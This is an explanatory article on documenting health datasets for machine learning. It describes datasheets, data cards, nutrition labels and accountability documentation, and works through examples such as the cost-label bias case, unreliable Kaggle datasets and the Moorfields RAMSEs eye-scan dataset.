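# Dataset documentation checklists and their use in assessing health AI resources

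## Why health datasets need documentation

Dataset documentation is a written account of a dataset's origin, content, processing, limits and permitted uses. In machine learning, it usually consists of answers to a fixed set of questions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known set, the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Other forms are specific to health data, including the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international consensus project. Creators fill in these forms for the datasets they release, and outsiders have begun to use the same questions to assess existing datasets, medical AI products and benchmarks.

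### Records, labels, training and testing

A health dataset is a collection of records, usually one for each patient, hospital visit or image. A record holds measurements, such as age and blood pressure, or the pixels of an x-ray. In most datasets for medical AI, it also holds a label, often a diagnosis, that a model learns to predict. The label column looks the same whether a radiologist typed the label, a clerk entered it as a billing code, or a program extracted it from a written report.

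Developers divide the records into separate sets before building a model. A program then adjusts the model's parameters until the model's predictions on the training set come close to the labels. The developers run the finished model on the test set, which they have held back, to estimate how well it will do with new patients. Many also keep a validation set for making tuning choices during development. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, requires testing data to provide an "independent evaluation" of the system.

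The independence of training and test sets is easy to lose. If one x-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of guiding principles published by the UK government, therefore advises developers to consider every source of dependence between the two sets, including shared patients, sites and data acquisition methods. Someone who downloads a folder of images without patient numbers cannot reliably check whether the sets share patients.

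### What a later user cannot recover from the files

Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022), a Google Research team, interviewed 21 experts for *Healthsheet*, their adaptation of the datasheet to health data. The experts included clinicians, engineers and specialists in law and bioethics. Many of their complaints were about small, specific facts. One could not tell whether a column headed "sex" meant sex at birth or the gender a patient had reported. Another asked whether a dataset defined a heart attack by blood test or by symptoms, because the definition affects how many women and people from ethnic minorities are included. A third said the origin of labels was often the hardest thing to understand, and gave chest x-rays as an example.

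Exclusions are even harder to detect, because the files contain no record of the people whom the creators left out. Some hospitals, for example, accept only patients referred by another doctor. A clinician in the same interviews said that x-rays from a particular neonatal unit would mean something definite to an insider but nothing to most other people. Even a standard measure can have a selective history. The EDSS, the most common disability score in multiple sclerosis, goes back to men whom the US Army hospitalised during the Second World War, which a user could not tell from a column of EDSS values.

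An outsider also cannot tell from images or blood counts what patients knew about the collection of their data. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators whether people were notified of the collection, whether they consented, in what exact words, and whether they could later withdraw consent.

Health datasets can be widely used even when their origins are undocumented. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data. One supposedly describes stroke patients and the other people with diabetes. The paper found no information on when, where, why or how either was collected, but it identified 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models from them. Three of the models had evidence of use in clinical practice.

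Some of those studies give an origin for the stroke data, but their accounts conflict. Two cite clinics in Bangladesh, another cites the electronic health records of the consultancy McKinsey, and another cites clinical volunteers, as Retraction Watch reported in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). The files contained thousands of duplicate observations and very few missing values, which is unusual in records of real care. Such warning signs can give users reason to stop, but they don't show where the data came from. By July 2026 journals had retracted seven articles that used the tables, according to the lead researchers' university, QUT (2026). The stroke table was still online late that month, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), and researchers were still training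 models on it.

Careful use does not make up for missing documentation either. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses a public table of 1,000 records and acknowledges that it could not establish whether the measurements came from real patients or from a partly or wholly synthetic process. The paper therefore treats the table only as a benchmark for methods. That is probably the best a user can do when the creator has documented nothing.

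### A cost label in place of need

A missing history is one kind of problem, but in the most closely studied case of a harmful data choice in health AI, many people knew about the choice.

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to score patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. Unlike most outsiders, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample held 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to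 2015.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were marked for automatic enrolment. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received a prompt to consider enrolment.

The score predicted total medical spending. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) offers useful terms for describing this. The target is what a system claims to predict, here the need for care. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the target, here cost. The label is the value in the records, here a dollar total from insurance claims.

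To look for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, which asks whether Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. If R is the score and Y the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have roughly equal costs, but their health differed. Among the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score.

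Both results follow from a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers drew on earlier work for other possible explanations: transport, the demands of jobs and child care, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that gap, and leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this.

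The researchers then used a simulation to estimate how the gap affected access. They replaced healthier White patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients marked for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions and could in principle have corrected the bias in the scores, but they corrected only a small part of it.

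In a further experiment, the team trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
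| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from the cost label to the health label lowers captured spending by about four percentage points and nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

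The algorithm openly used cost as its label, which was the industry's usual choice. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, but this finding was in a separate literature. A form that asked only for the label would have received the correct answer, "total expenditure", and the answer to a question about race, "not used", would have seemed reassuring. It would have been more useful to ask what the label was a proxy for, and for which patients the proxy might be inaccurate.

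### Documentation, quality and fitness for use

People often confuse a dataset's documentation, quality and fitness for use. Documentation is what somebody has written about the data. Quality is whether the values and labels are accurate and the records complete. Fitness for use is how well the data suit a particular purpose, so nobody can judge it without specifying that purpose.

The cost data in the care-management case were of good quality in this sense. Obermeyer and colleagues describe health costs as "well measured and readily available" in insurance claims. These data suit an insurer forecasting next year's spending, but they misled a programme that wanted to find the sickest patients. Adebamowo and colleagues state the general rule that a representation can be adequate for one use but not for another.

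Documentation can reveal that a dataset is unsound, but this helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, labelled half of them autistic, and shared the set on Kaggle. He wrote that he had taken the photographs from websites about autism, as The Transmitter reported in *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. Nobody could confirm a single diagnosis, and there was no evidence that any family had consented. Reading how he had made the dataset was enough for the psychologist Dorothy Bishop to call it "absolute bonkers". Researchers still used it, and by March 2026 the publisher Springer Nature had retracted 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, according to Becker's Behavioral Health in *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*.

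Kaggle and its critics disagree about the fitness of the stroke and diabetes tables for use. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on the platform are legitimate and "intended for benchmarking and development", and that they are no basis for medical decisions. That position is reasonable, but it relies on users knowing that a table is synthetic, and the creators of these two had supplied nothing that would establish whether they were. Most of the studies that used the tables recommended their models for patients.

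Better measurement would not remove the problem that the cost label exposed. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), which presents the STANDING Together recommendations, describes three ways data carry bias into medical AI. A dataset may hold too few people from some group, or an unrepresentative selection of them. Its records for that group may be incomplete or wrong. Even error-free records would still reflect the inequalities of the society that produced them. A quality check can catch much of the first two kinds of bias, but it would not have flagged the insurance claims, which had the third.

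Documentation does not verify a dataset's contents, and Gebru and colleagues explicitly decline to present datasheets as proof of them.

### Three jobs for one list of questions

The same list of questions can serve a dataset's creator, a later user and an outside auditor, and they need different things from it.

Documentation questions prompt dataset creators to think about their choices. Gebru and colleagues word the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and advise creators to read them all before collecting any data, while there is still time to change the plan. They also oppose automating the process, because reflection is much of its purpose. A hospital team that rewrites its patient leaflet after considering the question about consent has benefited from the form even if nobody reads the answers.

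Specific answers about a dataset help users decide whether it suits their task. Admissions of ignorance, such as "We do not know who assigned these labels," also help, even though they are awkward to make. Alderman and colleagues similarly argue that no dataset is free of limitations, so users should value a clear account of them and treat the lack of one as a limitation in itself.

An auditor, who may not plan to use the data, applies one checklist to many datasets and judges whether the information for each item is present, partly present or absent. The items need to be narrow and the scoring rules firm so that a second auditor could repeat the assessment. Questions that make a dataset's creator think are usually broader.

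The documentation forms were designed for dataset creators and users. Gebru and colleagues name these as the two key groups, and also mention policy makers and consumer advocates as readers. They say that their questions are not a checklist, and Alderman and colleagues likewise want their recommendations to "prompt proactive inquiry rather than acting as a checklist". Rostamzadeh and colleagues raise the possibility of auditing with the Healthsheet, but the benefits they list first are helping creators reflect on their work and helping users make informed choices.

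Gibson and colleagues audited the two Kaggle tables against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction-model studies. The score was zero out of nine. Auditors can easily agree on a zero because there is nothing to interpret, but even careful readers may well disagree about whether a vague sentence about consent counts as an answer.

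## How to fill in a datasheet

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with every part so that engineers can judge whether it will work in a particular circuit. In the first draft of their proposal, from March 2018, Gebru and colleagues describe a datasheet for a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. The datasheet lists the temperatures at which the capacitor works and includes a graph of how its capacitance declines over 1,000 hours.

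The draft also discusses why datasheets became common in electronics. Builders will not buy a component without one, and sellers may be liable if a component fails in an unsuitable use they did not rule out. Both pressures are weaker for datasets, because developers train models on data whose limits they do not understand, and it is hard to trace a model's failure back to its data. Unlike a capacitor's datasheet, which is mostly measurements, a dataset's is mostly its creators' account of what they did.

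### How the questions changed

Gebru and colleagues tested their first questions by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains photographs of faces from news sites. The second dataset contains movie reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University collected to train programs to tell praise from criticism. The test exposed gaps and redundant questions. The team revised the questions, gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies, and observed where the questions failed. Dozens of outside readers commented on the draft, and lawyers reviewed it. The revisions took about two years, and the final version appeared in 2021.

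The 2018 draft ended with a section on legal and ethical considerations, including a question about whether the dataset complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Product teams were more likely to answer such questions alongside the relevant stage of the work, so Gebru and colleagues distributed them among the other sections. They also added a section on uses and, on the lawyers' advice, replaced questions about compliance with questions about facts. An engineer may be unable to judge whether a dataset is lawful, but can usually say whether patients had a way to withdraw consent.

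The draft included a useful question, later removed, about whether the collection and processing of the data had achieved the purpose stated at the start of the datasheet and, if not, what the limitations were. Answering it might have revealed the problem with the cost label in the care-management case, because somebody would have had to compare the purpose, finding the sickest patients, with the label, total expenditure. Creators can restore the question, since Gebru and colleagues tell them in the fill-in template to add, revise or remove questions to suit their circumstances.

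### When to answer

The final version has seven sections, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. It contains 57 questions, though the count in some later papers is 56. Each section ends with the prompt "Any other comments?", and excluding these leaves 50 questions.

| Section | Questions, without the closing prompt | When creators should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | No stage specified |
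| Composition | 15 | Once collection is complete |
| Collection process | 11 | Once collection is complete |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Once these tasks are complete |
| Uses | 5 | No stage specified |
| Distribution | 6 | Before distributing the data |
| Maintenance | 7 | Before distributing the data |

A creator who has read the whole list of questions in advance will know to keep a copy of the raw data before cleaning starts. It also helps to answer the questions in stages, because a team that leaves them all until release has to reconstruct who assigned the labels and which records it dropped, perhaps after the people responsible have left.

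Filling in a datasheet takes working time. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of documentation tools, describes four patterns that may hold back the tools' adoption, including unaddressed demands on labour.

### A datasheet for eye scans

*Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* (Ong, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) documents RAMSEs, a dataset from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The dataset concerns the macula, the central part of the retina, which people need for reading and recognising faces. It holds more than 4.9 million images from 85,444 adults who first attended the hospital's retina service between February 2017 and July 2025. More than 1.4 million of the images are OCT scans, which use light to show the layers of the eye in cross-section.

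The paper combines the datasheet's questions with the STANDING Together recommendations and answers them in continuous prose. This is pleasant to read, but readers have to work out which questions the paper leaves unanswered.

### Motivation

The main question here is what task the creators made the dataset for and what gap they wanted it to fill. "To advance research into eye disease" would be too vague an answer, because it would fit any eye dataset.

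Ong and colleagues built RAMSEs primarily to test an existing AI model, the Moorfields-DeepMind algorithm, which diagnoses macular diseases from OCT scans and sorts patients by urgency. They also describe a gap in existing public datasets, which are small, concentrate on a few diseases and often omit patients' age, sex and ethnicity.

This answer explains later choices. For example, RAMSEs includes only patients whose first scan came from a Topcon or Heidelberg machine, partly because the algorithm was trained mainly on Topcon scans and a small number of Heidelberg ones. A developer whose clinic uses another make can see that the restriction is unrelated to the disease.

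The other motivation questions cover who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid for it. The answers help readers weigh commercial interests. For example, the affiliations on the RAMSEs paper include Topcon Healthcare, and Topcon is one of the two eligible scanner brands. The paper's second reason for choosing these brands is that Moorfields uses them most.

### Composition

Gebru and colleagues first ask what one instance of the data represents and how many there are. In RAMSEs an instance could be a patient, an eye or a scan, and the dataset has 85,444 patients, 169,346 eyes and 1,336,805 OCT scans of the macula. A creator who reported only the number of scans would make the dataset sound far more varied than it is.

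They then ask whether the data are a sample, of what larger set, and how anyone checked that the sample was representative. A useful answer names the people who are missing. Ong and colleagues list several such groups:

- patients under 18;
- patients without an OCT scan at their first visit, some of whom may have had trouble getting into position for the machine;
- patients who had opted out of the use of their records for research. About 7% of people in London have done so, and nationally the rate is higher among women (6.2%) than men (4.9%).

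Their answer on representativeness is weaker. They describe the ethnic diversity of the hospital's population as "representative of the UK" but don't report checking this, and the ethnicity of nearly half the patients is unknown.

Much of this section's value comes from its questions about labels and missing information. The RAMSEs paper gives figures that a user can act on, whereas "Some data are missing" would be true of almost any hospital dataset.

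| Information | Share of patients who have it |
|---|---|
| Age | 100% |
| Deprivation of home area | 94.2% |
| Ethnicity | 52.6% |
| Visual acuity at first visit | 43.8% |
| Structured label for macular disease at first visit | 25.2% |

The last row matters most to anyone training a diagnostic model. The labels come only from structured fields in the hospital's records, and the team has yet to extract diagnoses from clinicians' letters. RAMSEs also includes healthy eyes, so an eye without a label may be healthy or may have a disease recorded only in a letter. A developer who treated all unlabelled eyes as normal would train the model on some wrong labels. Some labels are also very rare. Macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, is recorded in 17,489 eyes, but retinal damage from the drug hydroxychloroquine is recorded in only two, both from the same patient.

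For ethnicity, the team also examined which patients had missing data. Patients with no recorded ethnicity were slightly younger than the others (median age 61 versus 65) but did not differ significantly in sex or deprivation. The share of patients with unknown ethnicity also rose over the years. Ong and colleagues conclude that the gaps are probably not random and warn users about possible bias. However, they coded missing values as "NA" and define this as "not applicable", which differs from "not recorded".

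Answers with this much detail also let readers check the arithmetic, and the paper's demographic table contains errors. The figures for sex add up to 85,174, which is 270 short of the total. Two digits were probably swapped in the number of men, which is printed as 40,584, because 40,854 would fit both the total and the printed percentage. The number of patients with unknown ethnicity is 40,657 in one row and 40,543 in another. The text also gives White patients as 20.9% of those with available ethnicity data, but that is their share of all patients. Their share of patients with known ethnicity is about 40%. The first two errors would hardly affect a study, but the third could mislead someone comparing RAMSEs with another population.

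Ong and colleagues leave two of Gebru and colleagues' composition questions partly or wholly unanswered. They acknowledge that routine records contain errors and recommend that experts regrade a representative subset to measure label accuracy, but they report no such measurement. They also recommend no division into training and test sets. Most patients contributed two eyes, and each eye has a median of four OCT scans, so users who divide the data by scan will put scans from the same patients in both sets.

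### Collection process

Gebru and colleagues distinguish between data observed directly, data people reported about themselves, and data derived from other data. They ask whether anyone validated the second and third kinds. RAMSEs contains all three. The scans are direct observations, and patients could report their ethnicity when they registered. The team derived deprivation from postcodes, using an official index that ranks small areas of England, and warns that an area's rank may not describe everyone who lives there. Writing only that demographic data came from hospital records would have been accurate, but it would have left out how ethnicity and deprivation were recorded and the limits of the deprivation index.

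The questions about instruments and dates are connected, because over eight and a half years Moorfields moved from older Topcon machines to newer ones and increasingly to Heidelberg's Spectralis. One older Topcon model produced 33.3% of the scans at first visits but only 23.6% of all scans. New patient numbers also fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted clinics, and the severity of disease at first visits may have changed. If a model does worse on recent patients, the cause may be a new machine rather than a change in the patients. A datasheet that gave only the date range "2017 to 2025" would omit all of these changes.

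Consent is harder to document well. RAMSEs has approval from a research ethics committee, and Ong and colleagues give the reference number. They did not need individual consent, because the records are anonymised and the hospital had already collected them. A patient advisory group advised on the curation and governance of the data. But the paper does not reproduce any notice given to patients, which a full answer would include. It also does not make clear what happens to the records of a patient who opts out after July 2025.

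The datasheet also includes a request to describe any analysis of the dataset's possible effects on the people in it. In response, the RAMSEs paper states that INSIGHT, the research hub that supplies the data, complies with UK data protection law. Gebru and colleagues' lawyers had advised them to stop requesting this kind of legal conclusion, and it gives readers little information about what anyone examined.

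### Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling

The preprocessing section of a datasheet has three questions: what the creators did to the data, whether they kept the raw version, and whether others can get the software. A common evasive answer to the first is "We cleaned the data using standard methods," which doesn't identify the methods.

A good answer has enough detail for a user to undo a processing step or allow for it. For example, Ong and colleagues explain how they put visual acuity on a single scale, logMAR, on which higher numbers mean worse sight. Some patients see too poorly to read a chart, so a clinician records whether they can count fingers, see a hand move or perceive light. The team converted these entries to 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7, and gave eyes with no perception of light 3.0. Anyone averaging the column needs to know that these values were assigned by convention.

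Their account of quality control is less helpful. Automated rules tested every field for accuracy, completeness and five other properties, and the team resolved discrepancies before finalising the dataset. The paper doesn't give the rules or the number of records that changed. The software that converted the images is proprietary, so an outsider could not repeat the conversion.

The movie-review datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues include as an example, is more exact about its labels. On a five-star scale, reviews with at least four stars count as positive and those with at most two as negative. Pang and Lee discarded the rest, so a program's score on the dataset reflects only how well it classifies strong opinions, which are presumably easier. The datasheet also records that the extraction program sometimes missed half stars, but it includes "additional unspecified automatic filtering"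 that a user can neither reverse nor assess.

### Uses

Creators find it easier to list possible uses of their data than uses to avoid. The RAMSEs paper, for example, proposes developing and testing AI models, studying how patients move through clinics, measuring treatment results and grouping patients by features of their scans. It explicitly rules out only the study of children. It also notes that the patients had already reached specialist care, so they may not resemble people seen by a general practitioner or optician, and that care outside London may differ.

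According to the paper's statement of purpose, RAMSEs has no ready-made labels for triage (how urgently each patient needed to be seen), although someone who read only the title would probably expect them. Researchers who want to test a triage model have to derive the correct answers from the clinical records, and two teams could derive them differently and report results that are not comparable.

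Gebru and colleagues also ask whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment or other harm. It is easy to answer this evasively, as they did in their own early datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They rated the risk of harm as "minimal" because the photographs were already public, then warned in the next answer against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. The warning is useful, but using public photographs in a face recognition system may still cause harm. A better answer would have started with the fact, reported elsewhere in the same datasheet, that 77.5% of the people are male and 83.5% are White.

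### Distribution

For a public dataset, the important questions are what licence applies, whether third parties restrict its use, and whether the data have a permanent identifier. According to the movie-review datasheet, the files are on Pang's page at Cornell, with no permanent identifier and no second archive, so readers can tell that the data could disappear if the page does.

Access to hospital data is usually restricted, so it is useful to state who decides on applications and on what grounds. The phrase "available on reasonable request" includes neither fact. Applicants for RAMSEs submit a formal proposal to INSIGHT, and an independent board that includes patients and members of the public judges whether the work is appropriate and would benefit patients. Successful applicants sign a data sharing agreement and analyse the data on a secure platform. They also pay on a "cost recovery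 basis", but the paper gives no amounts, which a small research group may need to know first.

### Maintenance

Gebru and colleagues ask who will look after the dataset, whether it will change, how users will learn of changes, and what will happen to old versions. In the movie review dataset, for example, the program that stripped out star ratings missed some, which a later version removed. A model using the earlier version could sometimes have taken the answer from the text. If a paper names the dataset but not the version, readers can't tell whether its results have this flaw.

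Ong and colleagues fix the current version of RAMSEs at July 2025. Future versions are to include data from other manufacturers' scanners, and diagnoses and visual acuity readings from clinicians' letters. These additions will change which patients have labels, so a model's measured accuracy could shift even if the model stays the same. The paper gives no dates for the new versions and does not state whether the current one will remain available. It also omits how long INSIGHT will keep the data and where users can find corrections. A list of errata would be the natural place to correct the totals in the demographic table.

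### Questions that nobody can answer

Gebru and colleagues accept that a dataset's creators may be unable to answer every question, and advise answering as many as possible rather than giving up on the datasheet. In their 2018 draft, they warned that organisations might hold back an imperfect datasheet to "complete" it.

People who fill in a datasheet for a dataset they did not create leave more gaps. Gebru and colleagues did not create the movie-review dataset, and they wrote its datasheet from a few web pages, a paper and the files that came with the data. Six of the questions on collection apply to every dataset, including those that don't concern people. They answered four of the six as unknown: how the collection procedures worked and whether anyone validated them; who collected the data; when they did so; and whether anyone reviewed the ethics. They had chosen this dataset largely because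 its documentation was exemplary, so outsiders documenting an ordinary dataset should expect to leave more blanks.

If an outsider writes "unknown", the creators may still have the information and a user can ask them, but if the creators write it, the information is probably lost. "N/A" is worse than "unknown". The movie-review datasheet uses it for the question about analysing the effects on the people concerned, so a reader cannot tell whether nobody did the analysis or the authors thought the question irrelevant.

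Some difficulties are outside the creators' control. Finding bias often requires demographic labels, but privacy rules or patients' choices may keep these out of the data, as with ethnicity in RAMSEs. Creators also cannot foresee every use. The format suits a finished dataset better than one that keeps growing, as hospital databases do. Gebru and colleagues recommend updating the datasheet with each new version if changes are infrequent, but give no procedure for data that change daily. Ong and colleagues avoided this problem by documenting a fixed copy.

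## Data cards, nutrition labels and machine-readable records

A completed datasheet is long, and most readers need only part of it. A developer comparing ten datasets may just want to know which include children, while a program that loads the files needs the name and type of every column. Several other formats suit these uses better. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the datasheet with four alternatives and found that more than half of the 138 pieces of information covered by the five formats appear in only one of them, so the choice of format affects what gets recorded.

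### Data cards

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed the data card at Google over two years, while helping 12 teams write 22 cards (*Data Cards*, 2022). They intended it for people who use or evaluate a dataset, including reviewers and policy staff who may never open the files. They recommended a different kind of document for the general public, so a hospital would need something other than a data card to inform its patients.

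The smallest unit of a card is a block, which has a title, a question and a space for the answer. The space may hold a list of choices, a table, a chart or free text. Related blocks form rows, and rows form sections. Within a row, the blocks become more detailed from left to right. Authors usually remove the questions once they have answered them.

The original template covers 31 themes. Many, such as funding, sources, labelling and maintenance, match the datasheet's questions. Others cover typical and unusual examples from the data, the safety of combining the dataset with others, and the specialist knowledge a user needs. Heinke and colleagues count 15 themes in the later template, each with several fields.

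Pushkarna and colleagues advise authors to split each theme into questions at three levels of detail, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. They use sensitive personal attributes as an example, which the table applies to the ethnicity data in RAMSEs, the Moorfields eye dataset.

| Level | Question | Possible answer for RAMSEs |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Which sensitive attributes does the dataset contain? | Ethnicity, among others |
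| Periscope | Where did the attribute come from, and how many records have it? | Patients could report it at registration; 52.6% have a recorded value |
| Microscope | What should users understand about it before relying on it? | The gaps are probably not random, so comparisons between ethnic groups may be biased |

Telescope questions are the easiest to answer and the least informative, but they let someone filter hundreds of cards. Software can often answer periscope questions from the data, sometimes more accurately than a person would. Microscope questions are the hardest, because authors have to explain decisions they may never have written down. Readers in the Google studies objected strongly to automating answers that contained assumptions or reasons.

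Some topics, such as consent, affect a dataset at every stage. For these, Pushkarna and colleagues suggest going through the dataset's origins, its factual attributes, the changes made to it, experience of using it, and individual examples. A team documenting consent would start with who set the terms and when they expire, then consider how the terms affect later processing and use.

#### What happened when teams wrote cards

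Pushkarna and colleagues also studied how more than 18 people made their cards. Many copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template. This saved time, but it left answers that were wrong for the new dataset, and errors in the first card spread to the copies. A hospital that reused its chest x-ray card for a second x-ray collection could easily carry over the wrong scanner or the wrong description of the labels.

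Producers also deleted blocks that seemed irrelevant and reworded questions to suit their data. Each change was defensible for a single card, but anyone who later copied that card lost the deleted questions, and the central team had to work hard to bring altered cards into line with a new template. When producers were unsure of an answer, they entered "N/A". The paper gives no count of how many producers did any of this, and all of them worked in one company. Still, these problems are easy to address by starting every card from the current blank template and offering "unknown" as an answer.

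Reviewing the cards was difficult too. Google first assigned two reviewers who did not know the dataset, but their comments were often speculative and hard to act on. Pushkarna and colleagues then collected 98 concepts that experts used to judge datasets and documentation, and reduced them to five dimensions:

- **Accountability:** whether the producers show ownership of the dataset and sound reasons for their decisions.
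- **Utility:** whether readers can work out if the dataset suits their task.
- **Quality:** whether the card explains the dataset's rigour, integrity and completeness clearly.
- **Consequences of use:** whether readers know what good or bad results to expect.
- **Risk and recommendations:** whether readers learn of the known risks and of any alternatives.

Reviewers rate each dimension from "poor" to "outstanding", give evidence for the rating and propose a next step. One reviewer rated a card's utility as average because the card named the model that the dataset was meant to evaluate but did not explain what the model did. That comment is easy to act on. But reviewers are rating the card, so they can rate the card's account of data quality highly without checking any records.

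The cards sometimes led teams to examine the data again. One team had labelled 100,000 people in photographs by apparent gender and age range, and its card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable. The team attributed the unknown labels to how small people appeared in the photographs, since 30% of the boxes drawn around them covered less than 1% of the image. It added a section about the boxes to the card.

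A second team spent about 20 hours on a data card for a set of biographies, which led it to reconsider some of its design decisions. Both teams started their cards only after finishing their datasets, which made the task feel much larger. Data cards probably suit an organisation with many datasets and a varied readership, if someone maintains the template.

### The Dataset Nutrition Label

The Dataset Nutrition Label borrows its idea from the panel on packaged food. Its design has changed a great deal since Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, presented the first generation, which consisted largely of statistics. It had seven modules:

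- three written ones, covering general metadata, provenance and the meaning of each variable;
- summary statistics for each variable;
- plots of any two variables against each other;
- a probabilistic model that generated synthetic data resembling the original;
- correlations with outside data, such as a census.

Only the metadata module was compulsory. The prototype handled tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, so it would have been no use for scans. Its strength was letting readers find suspicious patterns that the dataset's creators had missed. For example, a variable that closely follows the ethnic make-up of a neighbourhood may act as a proxy for ethnicity even if the dataset doesn't record ethnicity. But Holland and colleagues warn that detailed distributions could, in theory, allow an adversary to approximate the underlying data, which is a serious drawback for patient records.

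*The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 redesign of the label that followed feedback from data scientists. They had told the project team that they usually chose a dataset with a specific use in mind and did not want to browse general information. The redesigned label has an overview, a page of written answers based partly on the datasheet, and a page of alerts. On the alerts page, the reader selects a use and then a type of prediction, and the page displays the known problems relevant to them. An alert's colour shows whether there is a known way to mitigate the problem, but readers could mistake it for a measure of severity.

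The second generation of the Dataset Nutrition Label replaced the statistical modules with written content, though the project hoped to bring some statistics back. Two of its first labels described sets of melanoma images and were made with a team at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York.

The third generation of the nutrition label presents its main points in a compact display. According to Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project*, it has four areas: information about the label, metadata, a matrix of uses, and the risks of drawing inferences from the data. Small badges show, for example, whether the data concern people and whether they had an ethical review. Heinke and colleagues date this version to 2022, although the Consumer Reports page lists a planned launch in early 2023.

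Even a short label takes a lot of work to write. Heinke and colleagues count 51 questions behind the label, compared with 56 in a datasheet, and label writers answer them on the project's website. Unusually, the questions cover who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the dataset, so a reader can tell whether an answer of "unknown" came from the dataset's creators or from an outsider who could not find out.

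Because the alerts depend on a list of uses, a label may miss harms from uses that nobody anticipated, as Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who sees no alert may then wrongly conclude that there is no problem. The label works best for a public dataset with a few well-understood uses. It is harder to produce for restricted hospital data, because an outside team needs access to the records to write one.

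### Documents for each stage of development

Datasheets, data cards and labels all describe a dataset as a finished product. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes documenting the dataset's development, as software engineers do for a program. Each stage has its own document with a named owner.

| Document | What the team records | Template provided |
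|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Why it needs data, for which uses, and what properties the data must have | Yes |
| Design document | How it will meet the requirements, and which alternatives it rejected | Yes |
| Implementation diary | Decisions and surprises during collection and labelling, with reasons | No |
| Testing report | Whether the data meet the requirements, and what harm they could cause | Yes |
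| Maintenance plan | How it will find and correct errors and outdated data | No |

The method has no official name, and Heinke and colleagues call it accountability documentation. They count three documents, presumably the three with templates.

Separating requirements from design is the most useful feature. In the care-management case from the first section, the requirement was to find the patients who most needed care, and the design decision was to measure that need by cost. In a datasheet, both can end up in one sentence about predicting high-risk patients. With separate documents, a tester would have had to check the cost label against the stated requirement, and could have compared the health of Black and White patients with similar costs.

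The testing template has a row for each requirement, with the result and the evidence. A separate list shows which requirements were not tested and why. Testers also look for problems such as private information in the records or correlations that reproduce a stereotype. They can apply the same procedure to someone else's dataset by writing requirements for their own project and testing the data against them.

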